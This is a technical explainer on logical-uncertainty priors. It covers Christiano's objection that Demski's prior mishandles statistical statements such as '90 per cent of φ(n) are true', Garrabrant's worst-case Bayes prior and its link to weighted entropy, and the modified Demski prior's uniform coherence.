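Demski's prior has trouble with statements that hold without exception, because the probability of a universal claim can level off below 1. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, participants looked at statements that hold most of the time. Paul Christiano noticed that someone who uses the prior and learns that 90 per cent of a long list of statements are true may still give some of them a probability of about 0.5. Hahn wrote up the objection in a three-page note, and online readers, including Demski, argued about whether the objection was right.

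### Four requirements

Hahn's note describes a mathematician with a finite memory, who keeps only a set S of sentences in mind. Whenever S contains a sentence, it also contains the negation. The mathematician's probabilities obey three rules, which apply only inside S:

- The sentence "true" has probability 1.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ), if S contains all three sentences.
- Two equivalent sentences have the same probability, if some proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in S.

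The last rule relaxes logical omniscience. A mathematician who is certain of the axioms of PA must also be certain of their simple consequences, but may doubt a theorem if every proof of it uses a sentence outside S.

Many assignments obey these rules. To choose among them, the workshop settled on four further requirements:

1. A program can compute the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
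2. As S grows to take in the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which the sentences were added.
3. A sentence of length n has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, unless coherence forces it to be 0.
4. After conditioning on a statistical statement, for example that 90 per cent of φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true, each particular φ(k) has a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

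The participants spent most of their time trying to state the last of these requirements precisely. Hahn thought that, of the proposals already published, Demski's came closest to being satisfactory. It adapts easily to a finite S, since the process can draw sentences from S alone and stop when none are left. In that form it gives every sentence the required minimum probability and behaves well as S grows. It is also computable, though Hahn doubted that it could be computed quickly and saw no fast way to update it on new axioms. The only requirement it seems to fail outright is the statistical one.

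### Ninety per cent of 10^100 statements

Let φ be a property that the axioms don't constrain, so φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on are logically unrelated. If a sentence and its negation have equal weight, each φ(n) has probability 1/2. Let C be the sentence "exactly 90 per cent of φ(1), …, φ(10^100) are true". Someone who knows C and nothing else about φ would presumably give each of these statements a probability of 0.9.

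Suppose C is already on the list when Demski's process begins to draw statements about φ. At first C excludes nothing, so a fair coin in effect decides each φ(n) until 10^99 of them are false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 flips. The remaining 8 × 10^99 statements must then all be true. The average probability is right, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. If the process drew the statements in a random order, each would be equally likely to be decided by a coin flip, so each would have probability 0.9.

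The process draws short sentences more often, so they tend to come earlier in the order. Most numbers up to 10^100 have a hundred digits, which take about 332 bits to write. The statement φ(3) is far shorter, so the process almost certainly reaches it while coin flips still set the truth values, and its probability stays at about 0.5. Statements about typical hundred-digit numbers compensate with probabilities a little above 0.9.

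A large number can also have a short name. Hahn's example starts with a tower of sevens, 7^7^7^7, multiplies it by π, drops the fractional part and keeps the last hundred digits. The result should look like any other hundred-digit number, but its description is short, so the process reaches the statement about it early and gives it a probability of about 0.5. In effect, a short name counts as strong evidence of an exception under this prior. It makes φ(3) five times as likely to be false as the known frequency suggests, although φ has nothing to do with how people write numbers.

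### Ten statements, one of them false

The same effect occurs with only ten statements, and the numbers are then small enough to check. Let C now mean "exactly one of φ(1), …, φ(10) is false". Suppose C comes first on the list and the process then meets the ten statements in order.

A coin flip decides φ(1). If φ(1) is false, it is the single exception, so the other nine must be true. If φ(1) is true, another flip decides φ(2), and so on. For example, φ(5) is false only if the first four flips make φ(1) through φ(4) true and the fifth makes φ(5) false, which has probability 1/32.

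| Statement | Chance of being true |
|---|---|
| φ(1) | 1/2 |
| φ(2) | 3/4 |
| φ(3) | 7/8 |
| φ(5) | 31/32 |
| φ(9) | 511/512 |
| φ(10) | 511/512 |

If the first nine statements are all true, φ(10) must be false, so it has the same chance of being false as φ(9). The chances of being false add up to 1 across all ten statements, as they should. But C treats the statements alike, and an even division would give each a 1/10 chance of being false and a 9/10 chance of being true.

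### Does proper conditioning remove the problem?

One reader of the note objected that this calculation isn't conditioning. Under Demski's prior, putting C on the list first can give a different answer from conditioning on C, as it did with the five-sentence pool.

The difference is large here. Suppose the pool contains only the ten statements and their negations. Without C, the process decides every statement by a fair coin, so all 1,024 combinations of true and false are equally likely, whatever order the statements come up in. Conditioning on C leaves the ten combinations with a single false statement, each with probability 1/10. Each statement is true in nine of them, so its probability is 0.9. The reader concluded that the note had made a mistake.

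Hahn admitted that he had written it in a rush, but answered that C is itself a sentence in the language, so the process can draw it. His example has three statements, a, b and c, and C is the statement that exactly one of them is true. The process might decide a first, then C, then b and c.

- With probability 1/4, a is true and C is true. Then b and c must both be false.
- With probability 1/4, a is false and C is true. A coin then decides which of b and c is the true one.
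- With probability 1/2, C is false, and conditioning discards the run.

Given C, a has probability 1/2 and b and c have 1/4 each, so even proper conditioning doesn't give 1/3 to each. The order matters because C was already on the list when the process reached b and c. In Demski's prior, this would happen if a and C were short and b and c were long.

Who is right depends on how lists that satisfy C usually come about. If the coins happen to satisfy C by themselves, the reader's calculation applies and every statement gets probability 0.9. If the process draws C before the coins have settled whether C holds, short statements stay near 0.5. Suppose C takes 300 bits to write, however many statements it covers.

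| Number of statements | Chance that fair coins make exactly 90 per cent true | Chance that the process draws C in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2⁻⁷ | below 2⁻²⁵⁰ |
| 1,000 | about 2⁻⁵³⁶ | between 2⁻³⁰⁰ and 2⁻²⁵⁰ |
| 10^100 | about 2 to the minus 5 × 10^99 | close to 1/2 |

With ten statements, practically every list on which C is true comes from the coins, so the reader's 0.9 is correct. But the chance that the coins hit exactly 90 per cent halves with roughly every two statements added, and at somewhat more than 500 statements, C becomes more likely to be true because it was drawn than because of the coin flips.

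The last entry in the table may look surprising, since C has only a 2⁻³⁰⁰ chance of coming up on any one draw. But the process never stops drawing, and after about 2³⁰⁰ (2 × 10^90) draws, it will probably have drawn C or its negation. By then at most 2 × 10^90 of the statements have a truth value. Contradicting C would take more than 10^99 false statements or more than 9 × 10^99 true ones, so C and its negation are both still possible, and the process accepts whichever it draws first. (This ignores general laws about φ, such as "every φ(n) is true", which the process may have accepted earlier and which can exclude C.) So for Hahn's list of 10^100 statements, runs in which the process drew C outweigh runs with lucky coins by an enormous factor, and conditioning properly doesn't fix the prior.

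### Simple rules and patternless sequences

Demski wasn't convinced either, for a different reason. He pointed out that the statements may be logically independent without being probabilistically independent. Learning C eliminates every theory in which C is false, and the remaining theories include some very simple ones, such as "φ holds of every number not divisible by 10". He thought a rule like this would be much more probable than theories with exceptions scattered at random among the short-named numbers. He even expected C to raise the probability of the next statement beyond the range C covers.

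If rules of this kind carried most of the probability, the prior might do quite well. Under Demski's rule, the exceptions are the numbers ending in 0. Nine similar rules each make a different last digit the exception, and each of the ten rules makes exactly 90 per cent of the statements true. Each number is an exception under only one of the ten, so a prior that weighted them equally would give every φ(n) a probability of 0.9.

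No one in the discussion worked out how probable such a rule is, but we can estimate it roughly. If the rule takes 80 bits and short statements such as φ(1) and φ(2) take about 10, the process usually decides the short statements long before it draws the rule, and each decision has an even chance of contradicting the rule. To be accepted, the rule more or less has to come up in the first few thousand draws, which has a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁸.

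For 1,000 statements, 2⁻⁶⁸ is far above both other figures in the table, so simple rules dominate and Demski's defence holds, though the values then depend on which rules happen to be shortest. For 10^100 statements, 2⁻⁶⁸ is negligible beside 1/2. Each way of scattering the exceptions by coin is far less probable than the rule, but there are so many ways that together they have nearly all the probability. So the defence fails on Christiano's example, at least if C is short compared with the typical statement it describes.

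One workshop participant replied with a case in which no rule as short as "not divisible by 10" fits the observations. Each statement in a sequence independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, or the sequence is too complicated for anybody to distinguish from one like that. After a great many observations, a reasoner should be confident that about 90 per cent of the next 10^100 statements will be true. The case tests whether the prior would give each new statement 0.9 or let the probabilities of those with short names drift back towards 0.5.

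The answer that came back was only partly reassuring. A theory can imply a frequency without predicting any particular case. Take two new properties F and G about which the axioms say nothing, and add the rule that φ(n) holds exactly when F(n) or G(n) does. If coins decide F(n) and G(n), then φ(n) is true three times in four, and more elaborate rules get closer to 0.9. (Demski's process gives a slightly lower figure, because it may draw φ(n) before F(n) or G(n). If all six sentences and negations are equally likely to come up, φ(n) has probability 2/3. With nine new properties in place of two, the same calculation gives 9/10.)

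Evidence would favour theories of this kind. A particular sequence of 1,000 results with 900 true has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if fair coins produced it, and about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹ if each result had a 0.9 chance of being true. This factor of 2⁵³¹ more than offsets the prior's penalty for a rule a few hundred bits long, so the prior can learn a frequency from examples. But the person who proposed these theories conceded that the simpler statements might still end up closer to 0.5. This could happen, for example, if the process draws a short statement before it draws the rule, because a coin has then already decided whether the statement is true. If all the statements observed so far have long names, the observations are not evidence against such runs.

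### From a frequency to a single case

In another comment, a workshop participant distinguished generalisation from specialisation. Generalisation goes from instances to a pattern, such as "φ holds of all odd numbers" or "φ holds of 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10 million". Specialisation goes from the pattern back to an instance. The participant thought that most existing proposals, including Demski's, could already generalise, and that Christiano had found a fault in how they specialise.

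Examples can't make Demski's prior certain of a universal statement, which Demski had called its main problem in August, in *Progress in Logical Priors*. It is still useful to distinguish universal statements from statistical patterns. If φ holds of all odd numbers, φ(994,543) follows by logic alone. Knowing that φ holds of 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10 million doesn't settle whether φ(994,543) is true, and giving it probability 0.9 requires some principle for treating the cases alike.

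It isn't obvious what that principle should be. Suppose that φ(994,543) is equivalent to the twelfth statement in another sequence, where only 30 per cent of the statements are true. Both frequencies are known and both apply. The workshop's requirement allows an exception when one is needed for coherence, but here any probability from 0.3 to 0.9 is coherent.

There is also an argument for letting the length of a number's name affect the probability of sentences about it. One reader of the note asked what should happen if φ is true of only one number. A short theory can pick out a number only if the number has a short description, so someone who expects the truth about φ to be simple should expect the number to be simple too. On this view, Demski's prior is right to treat φ(3) differently from a statement about a random hundred-digit number.

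I don't think this reaches Christiano's example, though.

C allows 10^99 exceptions, but fewer than 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10^90) numbers have a description shorter than 300 bits. Nearly all the exceptions must therefore lack a short description, and C gives no reason to expect numbers with short descriptions to be exceptions more often than other numbers.

MIRI later treated frequencies as a separate problem. Its *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes a reasoner who can't tell whether a claim is true but knows that 90 per cent of similar claims have been. Part of the problem is working out which claims count as similar. The accompanying algorithm learns from the results of small computations to predict the results of large ones. It has to find the frequency as well as apply it, whereas Hahn's mathematician knows the frequency from the start.

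### Repairs that stayed unfinished

The simplest fix is to pick a model at random from those that fit the evidence, instead of drawing sentences. For a finite S, this means choosing uniformly among the consistent assignments of true and false to its sentences. Each of the ten statements then gets probability 0.9, whether or not C is in S. A workshop participant raised two objections to this fix.

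The result depends heavily on what S contains. If S contains only one undecided sentence a, then a has probability 1/2. Suppose we add ten sentences that are all true if a is false and completely open if a is true. There are then 1,024 combinations in which a is true and only one in which it is false, so the probability of a rises to 1024/1025, although nobody has learned anything about a. The other difficulty is that a finite memory can't hold 10^100 statements. C would have to be about the statements φ(n) that are in S, and the participant didn't know how to make that work. The workshop had also considered a mixed process that draws sentences for a while and then, at a random moment, switches to choosing a model.

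Hahn's note lists three other ideas, none polished enough to count as a proposal. One is Christiano's suggestion to choose the prior that maximises a quantity resembling entropy, an idea he later developed separately. The other two directly address the 90 per cent example.

The idea Hahn found most promising was to change the evidence rather than the prior. The mathematician would condition on "a φ(n) drawn at random according to the length weight w is true with probability 90 per cent" instead of "90 per cent of the φ(n) are true". Short statements then count for more in the average. Suppose they carry half the total weight and all have probability 0.5. The weighted average could then be at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which contradicts the evidence. For the weighted average to reach 0.9, the probabilities of the short statements must average at least 0.8.

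The obstacle is that the language has no symbol for w, which belongs to the process that draws the sentences. Hahn thought one could add new symbols and coherence rules that make them behave like w, but the note doesn't give the rules. Even with them, the evidence would fix only an average probability, so the prior could assign 0.8 to short statements and 1 to long ones instead of 0.9 to each.

The other idea uses compression. Unless the statements behave like independent fair coins, one can replace them with a different set of sentences that is shorter in total and determines all the originals. For example, if exactly one of eight statements is false, three sentences are enough to locate it:

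- "The false one is among the last four."
- "The false one is in the second pair of its four."
- "The false one is the second of its pair."

If coin flips decide whether these three sentences are true, each of the eight positions has probability 1/8, so each original statement is true with probability 7/8, as symmetry requires. For 10^100 statements of which 90 per cent are true, about 4.7 × 10^99 such sentences would be enough.

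Hahn hoped that the problem might disappear if the process drew groups of sentences together, or favoured informative sentences as well as short ones. Demski's process instead weighs each sentence separately by its length. Because φ(3) is shorter than any sentence that describes where 10^99 exceptions lie, the process would still settle φ(3) by a coin flip first. Hahn rated this idea below the one about w, and the note does not define how to draw the groups or measure how informative a sentence is.

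## What did Christiano and Garrabrant propose instead of sampling theories?

Demski's prior takes its probabilities from a random process. Christiano and Garrabrant instead defined a measure of how good an assignment of probabilities is and chose the assignment that scores best on it. Christiano also wanted probabilities that a computer could calculate quickly, which meant relaxing coherence. Gaifman had suggested a way to relax it in 2004.

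### Consistency inside a finite set

Gaifman's proposal requires a reasoner to be consistent only across deductions that stay inside a finite set of sentences. Mersenne, for example, believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, but it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. If his set contains neither this product nor the steps of the multiplication, no deduction within it leads from his belief to 0 = 1. By Gaifman's standard he is consistent until those sentences are added.

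A program can check this kind of consistency. It marks the axioms in the set, then marks every sentence in the set that follows from the marked ones by a single rule, and repeats until a round adds nothing. With a million sentences, at most a million rounds can add something, whereas a search through all proofs has no such limit.

The mathematician in Hahn's note, who keeps a finite set S in mind, works under rules of the same kind. Those rules can accept probabilities that no coherent assignment allows. Take three unrelated sentences x, y and z. Let S contain them, every conjunction of two of them or their negations, and the negations of all these. Now give x, y and z probability 1/2 each, and for each pair put

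- 1/2 on "x and not-y" and 1/2 on "not-x and y",
- 0 on "x and y" and 0 on "not-x and not-y".

The reasoner is then certain that the members of every pair have opposite truth values. The sums work out, since P(x) = P(x and y) + P(x and not-y) = 0 + 1/2. But two of any three sentences must have the same truth value, so the three certainties can't all be right. The contradiction appears once S includes the eight conjunctions of all three sentences or their negations. Each conjunction gives two of the sentences the same truth value, so each must have probability 0, but the eight probabilities must add up to 1.

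This drawback is worth accepting because it reduces the computation needed. Fifty sentences have about 10^15 combinations of true and false, and full coherence requires finding non-negative weights for all the consistent ones. The same fifty sentences have only 4,900 conjunctions of two sentences or their negations.

### An entropy weighted by sentence length

Many assignments satisfy the rules on a given S. At the December 2013 workshop, Christiano suggested choosing the one that maximises something like entropy, because he thought such a description would suit a computer best. The entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p is

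H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with logarithms to base 2.

It is 1 bit when p is 1/2, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Christiano's version adds up the entropies of the sentences in S, each multiplied by its length weight:

G(P) = the sum of w(φ) × H(P(φ)), with one term for each sentence and its negation.

Hahn calls the formula a naive implementation of the idea and prints it as the sum of w(φ)P(φ) log P(φ) over S, with no minus sign. That sum is greatest when the reasoner is certain whether each sentence is true, so the minus sign must have been left out by mistake. If it is restored and each sentence has the same weight as its negation, the formula is G.

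Unlike G, ordinary entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over all the consistent combinations of true and false. Maximising it, which was the workshop's simplest fix, makes every combination equally likely. This raised the probability of a sentence a from 1/2 to 1024/1025 when S gained ten sentences that are true if a is false and open if a is true. Maximising G leaves a at 1/2, because the ten new sentences can also have probability 1/2 each if they are all false whenever a is true, which makes every term in the sum as large as possible. Hutter and colleagues also look for the least biased way to extend some given beliefs, but they measure bias against a prior Q that they must already have, whereas G needs only the weights.

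Standard methods can quickly maximise a function like G under linear constraints if the list of constraints is short. The local rules can give a short list, but full coherence requires first finding out which combinations are consistent.

### Christiano's 2014 report

Christiano, then a student at UC Berkeley and a research associate at MIRI, published *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* in June 2014. Its aim is broader than the workshop note's. In the abstract, he proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. He says the main technical difficulty is deciding which logical consistency requirements to relax.

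The rules have to be relaxed enough to make the algorithm fast, but not so much that it becomes useless. If S contains a sentence φ and an observation E but not "φ and E", the rules assign no value to P(φ and E). The reasoner then can't calculate P(φ | E) = P(φ and E)/P(E), so the evidence has no effect on φ. But if S has to contain the conjunction of φ with every combination of observations, its size doubles with each new observation. Christiano wanted to keep both useful inference and correct updating, but the abstract gives no guarantees about frequencies or about how the probabilities behave as the reasoner's resources grow.

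The report also discusses how mathematics relates to experience. Christiano treats a mathematical theory as latent structure that constrains physical observations. In statistics, a latent variable is one that nobody observes directly but that explains why observed quantities are correlated. Suppose a program prints either 0 or 1, and a reasoner who can't run it in their head gives each answer probability 1/2. Two computers run the program, and each independently displays the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Before either screen shows a result, the second has an even chance of showing 1. Once the first screen shows 1, that chance rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The screens are correlated, even though no signal has passed between the machines, because both depend on the same mathematical fact.

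Whole theories can play this role too. Suppose a set of axioms starts with probability 1/1000 and implies the results of ten long computations that would otherwise look like coin flips. If all ten results match, the axioms' probability rises to about 0.51, and after twenty matches it is above 0.999. Realistic observations can therefore be evidence about abstract mathematical facts, as claimed in the paper's abstract. A coherent reasoner who accepts PA already knows the program's output, so it learns nothing from the screens.

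MIRI presented Christiano's report as a broader, algorithmic look at these questions, before he returned to the earlier topic of how a system that reasons with probabilities can define truth. When Soares announced his survey with Fallenstein, he referred readers who wanted more technical material to the report. One reader objected to judging a prior by its limit alone and argued for testing the limit of the whole algorithm. Soares agreed. He expected researchers would have to develop a prior and its approximation together.

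### Scoring against the least favourable completion

Garrabrant's proposal keeps full coherence and reaches it from an unusual direction. Picture an adversary who sees the reasoner's probabilities for every sentence and then chooses a completion of the base theory, such as PA or the axioms of set theory. The reasoner gets a score for each sentence:

- w(φ) × log P(φ) if φ is true in the chosen completion,
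- w(φ) × log(1 − P(φ)) if φ is false in it.

The Bayes score is the sum over all sentences. It is never above 0, and confident errors lower it the most. The weights add up to 1, so a reasoner who assigns 1/2 to every sentence scores −1 whichever completion the adversary picks. Garrabrant's prior is the assignment with the highest worst-case score over all completions.

Garrabrant proves that the best assignment obeys the laws of probability, although the definition does not include them. The proof uses a method for repairing any violation. Suppose that a reasoner gives φ probability 0.5 and ψ probability 0.9, and then learns that they are equivalent. If each sentence has weight 1/2 and we ignore all others, the repair takes the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the mean is 3 to 1 and both probabilities become 0.75.

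| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | −0.576 | −0.415 |
| Both false | −2.161 | −2.000 |

The score rises by 0.161 in either case. An assignment that breaks a law of probability can always be changed in this way to score higher in every completion, so it can't have the highest worst-case score. Two different assignments can't tie for the highest, because taking the geometric mean of their odds for each sentence would give an assignment with a higher worst-case score than both.

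Conversely, no change to a coherent assignment can raise its score in every completion by more than some fixed amount. Garrabrant therefore proposed measuring an assignment's incoherence by the largest gain available in all completions at once. This is useful because any program that works towards a coherent prior over PA produces incoherent assignments along the way.

The problem of merging two probabilities came before the prior. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins with a June 2013 forum post on combining different probabilities for the same event. He wanted an agent with beliefs about two facts to be able to reconcile those beliefs if the facts turned out to be logically equivalent.

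### Two atoms and one axiom

Suppose a language has two atomic sentences, a and b, and the axiom "a implies b". The axiom allows three completions, in which both are true, only b is true, or both are false. Every sentence the axiom leaves undecided is equivalent to a, to b, to m = "b and not-a", or to the negation of one of these. Let a and b each have weight 0.4 and m, which is longer, have weight 0.2, where each weight covers a sentence and its negation together.

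| Assignment | P(a) | P(b) | P(m) | Score, both true | Score, only b true | Score, both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Completions equally likely | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | −0.985 | −0.785 | −0.985 |
| Demski's process | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.920 | −0.942 | −0.920 |
| Garrabrant's prior | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.258 | −0.926 | −0.926 | −0.926 |

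In the Demski row, the list starts with the axiom, and a, not-a, b and not-b are drawn with equal chances. The result is close to the optimum, but an adversary could still pick the completion where only b is true. Under Garrabrant's prior, all three scores are equal, so the adversary has nothing to exploit. Assigning probability 1/2 to every sentence is incoherent, because P(b) should equal P(a) + P(m). Its incoherence by Garrabrant's measure is 1 − 0.926 = 0.074.

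The probabilities depend heavily on the weight of m. If m weighed as much as a and b, the three completions would be equally likely. If m weighed nothing, the best choice would be P(a) = P(b) = 1/2, which gives no probability to b being true without a.

Correcting the initial probabilities also gives the last row. Exactly one of a, m and not-b is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but each starts at 1/2 and the sum is 3/2. Multiplying the odds of a and of not-b by 0.59, and the odds of m by 0.59², or 0.348, gives probabilities of 0.371 for a and not-b and 0.258 for m, which add up to 1. The factor for m is squared because m has half the weight, and a sentence with less weight has to move further to change the score by the same amount.

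### One prior reached from two directions

In the table, Garrabrant's prior has a score of −0.926 and a weighted entropy G of 0.926. The two values are linked because the assignment with the best worst-case score is also the coherent assignment with the greatest G. Garrabrant's prior is therefore the same as the fully coherent form of Christiano's naive suggestion, as long as a sentence and its negation have the same weight.

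The argument goes in three steps:

1. Let P be the coherent assignment with the greatest G, and move a little of its probability towards some completion M. G can't rise. Working out the rate of change shows that this is the same as saying that P scores at least as well in M as it does on average, where the average uses P's own probabilities for the completions.
2. That average score is exactly −G(P). So P never scores below −G(P) in any completion.
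3. Take any other assignment and average its score with the same probabilities. The average comes out below −G(P), because the logarithmic score rewards honest reporting. Its worst score is no better than its average.

In the comments on his proposal, Garrabrant mentioned an unchecked proof sketch by Demski that the best assignment's worst-case score equals its average score. That result is consistent with these steps.

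### Do the values settle?

Hahn's second requirement was that the probabilities approach a coherent limit as S grows, regardless of the order in which sentences are added. Weighted entropy meets this requirement because long sentences have too little weight to keep changing the probabilities of short ones. If the added sentences have a total weight one-thousandth that of a and introduce no new logical constraints, P(a) can change by at most 0.02.

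New constraints can move it much further, for example when S grows enough to contain a refutation of a. But constraints are never removed, so any limit of the successive answers satisfies all of them and is coherent. Every coherent assignment is permitted at every stage, so the greatest G at each stage is at least the greatest coherent G, up to the tiny weight of the sentences not yet in S. The limit's G is therefore at least the greatest coherent G. Only one coherent assignment has a G that great, so the answers converge to it.

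Garrabrant's *worst case bayes open problems* begins by asking whether a program can approximate the prior, and he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if he had missed an easy proof. The entropy argument gives an easy proof that a program can. At stage t, the program maximises G under the constraints given by the contradictions it has found in t steps. These constraints involve finitely many sentences, and the program assigns 1/2 to all the others. By the argument just given, its answers converge to the prior, though with no known bound on the error, as for any coherent assignment over PA.

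Garrabrant had been trying to prove something more specific. He imagined a theorem prover that keeps printing theorems of the form "exactly one sentence in this list is true". After each one, the reasoner adjusts the listed probabilities until they add up to 1, in the one way that keeps the score equal in all completions, as in the correction of a, m and not-b. He believed that, given a well-behaved theorem prover, this procedure converges, that it converges to his prior, that its limit still has the same score in every completion, and that the prior itself does too. He showed that proving the third claim would settle the others. A limit of the procedure must be coherent, so no other assignment of probabilities can score better in every completion. If the limit also has the same score in every completion, no other assignment has a better worst score.

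The obstacle is that the score can converge while the probabilities, in principle, keep moving forever. Every correction raises the score, which can't exceed 0. But a correction of size δ raises it by only about δ², so moving a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 in a thousand equal steps raises the score by roughly a thousandth as much as a single step would.

Completions can also fail to have equal scores in the limit. Participants in the discussion considered infinitely many mutually exclusive sentences, where the k-th has weight proportional to 2^(−k) and odds of 2^(−2^k). Weight times log-odds is then the same for every k, so the completion in which the k-th sentence is true scores lower than the completion in which all of them are false, by an amount that doesn't depend on k. Yet as k grows, the two completions disagree only about sentences whose total weight shrinks to zero. The example assigns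 probability 1/2 to all other sentences, which is incoherent, and Garrabrant didn't know whether a coherent assignment could behave this way.

### Why Garrabrant preferred Demski's prior

Garrabrant posted his own prior because it had interesting properties, but he thought it was not nearly as good as the modified Demski prior, or even the original. He gave no reasons for this ranking, though calculations show two weaknesses in his prior.

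One problem is that his prior can give unlikely hypotheses extremely low probabilities. His proof guarantees a consistent sentence of weight w a probability of at least 2^(−1/w). For a sentence of 20 bits, that is about 2 to the minus one million, whereas Demski's prior guarantees about 2⁻²⁰. The actual probability can also be extremely low. Suppose that exactly one of four sentences is true, that three of them are 10 bits long and the fourth is 20, and that no other sentences count. The three short ones get almost exactly 1/3 each. The long one has 1/1024 the weight of each short one, and the maximum of G gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. It would take over a thousand correct coin-flip predictions to make that hypothesis credible, compared with about twenty if its probability were 2⁻²⁰. The prior therefore does not meet the workshop's requirement of a minimum probability.

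The prior also does badly with statistical patterns. If an axiom makes exactly one of φ(1), …, φ(10) false and the ten statements have equal weight, each correctly gets probability 0.9. But if φ(1) is two bits shorter than the rest, it weighs four times as much, and maximizing G over these ten sentences alone gives φ(1) a probability of 0.65 and each of the others 0.93. The log-odds of a statement are inversely proportional to its weight, so a heavy statement stays near 1/2, where its entropy is large. In the workshop's example of 10^100 statements, with the 90 per cent figure as an axiom and only those statements counted, φ(3) would get almost exactly 0.5. Demski's prior gives the same wrong answer because of the order in which its process reaches the sentences.

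Equal weights would repair the frequencies, but they are impossible over an infinite language. On a finite S, the many long sentences would outweigh the short ones, so the values might no longer converge. MIRI's researchers later faced a similar conflict. They found one method that respects the logical relations between claims and another that learns from frequencies, but had difficulty doing both with one method.

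## Does sampling programs instead of sentences repair the prior?

The modified Demski prior of 2014 samples programs instead of sentences, and a single program may print infinitely many sentences. Approximations to this prior satisfy many logical relations between sentences long before the computation reaches proofs of those relations. Sampling programs helps much less with frequencies, such as the fact that about one in ten digits of pi should be a 7, and researchers came to treat frequencies as a separate problem.

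### Drawing whole lists of sentences

The process feeds random bits to a universal computer and reads the output as a list of sentences:

1. Start with the base theory.
2. Feed the computer a fresh, endless stream of random bits. Its output may also go on forever.
3. If the whole output is consistent with the sentences kept so far, keep all of it. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

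P(φ) is the probability that the process keeps φ at some point. A short run might go like this, where p and q are sentences and F is a property that the axioms leave open:

| Draw | What the program prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | Kept |
| 2 | q, not-p | Both discarded |
| 3 | F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on forever | All kept |
| 4 | not-F(12) | Discarded |
| 5 | "some number lacks F" | Kept |

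The process discards the second program's q, although q was harmless, because that program also printed not-p. Another program has to supply q later. The process keeps the fifth program's sentence because a nonstandard number may lack F.

For every sentence, some program prints only that sentence, and that program is sampled repeatedly. The list therefore grows into a completion, as in Demski's version, and P is coherent. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues add that a consistent sentence has probability at least 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of a program that prints only that sentence. A sentence with a million symbols in a regular pattern may need a program of only a few hundred bits.

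Like any coherent prior that a program can approximate, the new one can't make every true Pi-1 sentence certain.

### What a program can express and a sentence cannot

PA has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for each formula. A short program can print them all, so the new process has a positive chance of drawing all of PA at once. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* gives this as the standard example of what the modification achieves.

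A single sentence can also cover an infinite list if the language is slightly richer. For a program W, the sentence "every sentence that W prints is true" is only a little longer than W. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains that the important difference is what can block the list.

Suppose W prints "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", then the same claim about 1, 2, and so on. PA proves each of these claims. The original process may still draw "W prints a false sentence" early on and keep it, since PA can't refute it. It must then reject "every sentence that W prints is true".

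The new process rejects W only if finitely many of W's sentences contradict the list, which cannot happen if W prints only theorems. It therefore accepts W even if the list already contains "W prints a false sentence." The list then describes a model in which W prints its false sentence at some nonstandard step, while everything it prints at an ordinary step is true. Because W prints its claims one by one, they cover exactly the ordinary numbers, which no first-order "for all" can do.

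Both priors give theorems probability 1 in the limit, so for theorems they differ only in their approximations. The approximations differ because a program may print theorems much faster than anyone can prove them.

### Respecting logic along a sequence

Any program that searches through all proofs eventually gets each provable sentence right, so testing it on one sentence shows little. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Introduction* proposes making the questions harder as the program gets more time. The test then uses the value the program assigns to the first sentence in a sequence at stage 1, to the second at stage 2, and so on.

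*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2* (2015) turns this into a definition. Write Pₜ(φ) for the approximation's value for φ at stage t. Take a program that prints sentences one after another forever, and let φₜ be the latest sentence it has printed by time t. The approximation is uniformly coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. Pₜ(0 = 1) tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, Pₜ(φₜ) converges.
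3. If, from some point on, it is provable that exactly one of φₜ, ψₜ and χₜ is true, the sum Pₜ(φₜ) + Pₜ(ψₜ) + Pₜ(χₜ) tends to 1.

For example, let f be a program that takes a number as input and may run for a very long time. The three sentences could be "f outputs an even number on input t", "f outputs an odd number on input t" and "f outputs no number on input t". Exactly one is true for each t, and this is easy to prove without running f. Uniform coherence requires the three values to add up to nearly 1 at late stages, even if running f on input t takes far more than t steps.

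A program may also print the same sentence over and over. For these constant sequences, the conditions imply that each sentence's value converges and that the limits are coherent, so uniform coherence implies ordinary coherence in the limit.

### Why the new approximation passes

At stage t, the approximation draws 2ᵗ strings of random bits and runs the universal computer on each for 2ᵗ steps. It goes through the resulting lists in order and keeps each one unless a long but limited search finds a contradiction. Pₜ(φ) is the probability that φ is on the final list. In the 2016 version, each string has 2ᵗ bits, so an exact calculation must cover 2 to the power 4ᵗ combinations of bits, or 2¹⁰²⁴ at stage 5.

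An extra rule makes the search reject any list that it would reject both with φ added and with not-φ added. This prevents the search from rejecting both φ and not-φ forever, as Demski's program could.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein. For the third condition, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some program W prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. All these sentences are theorems.
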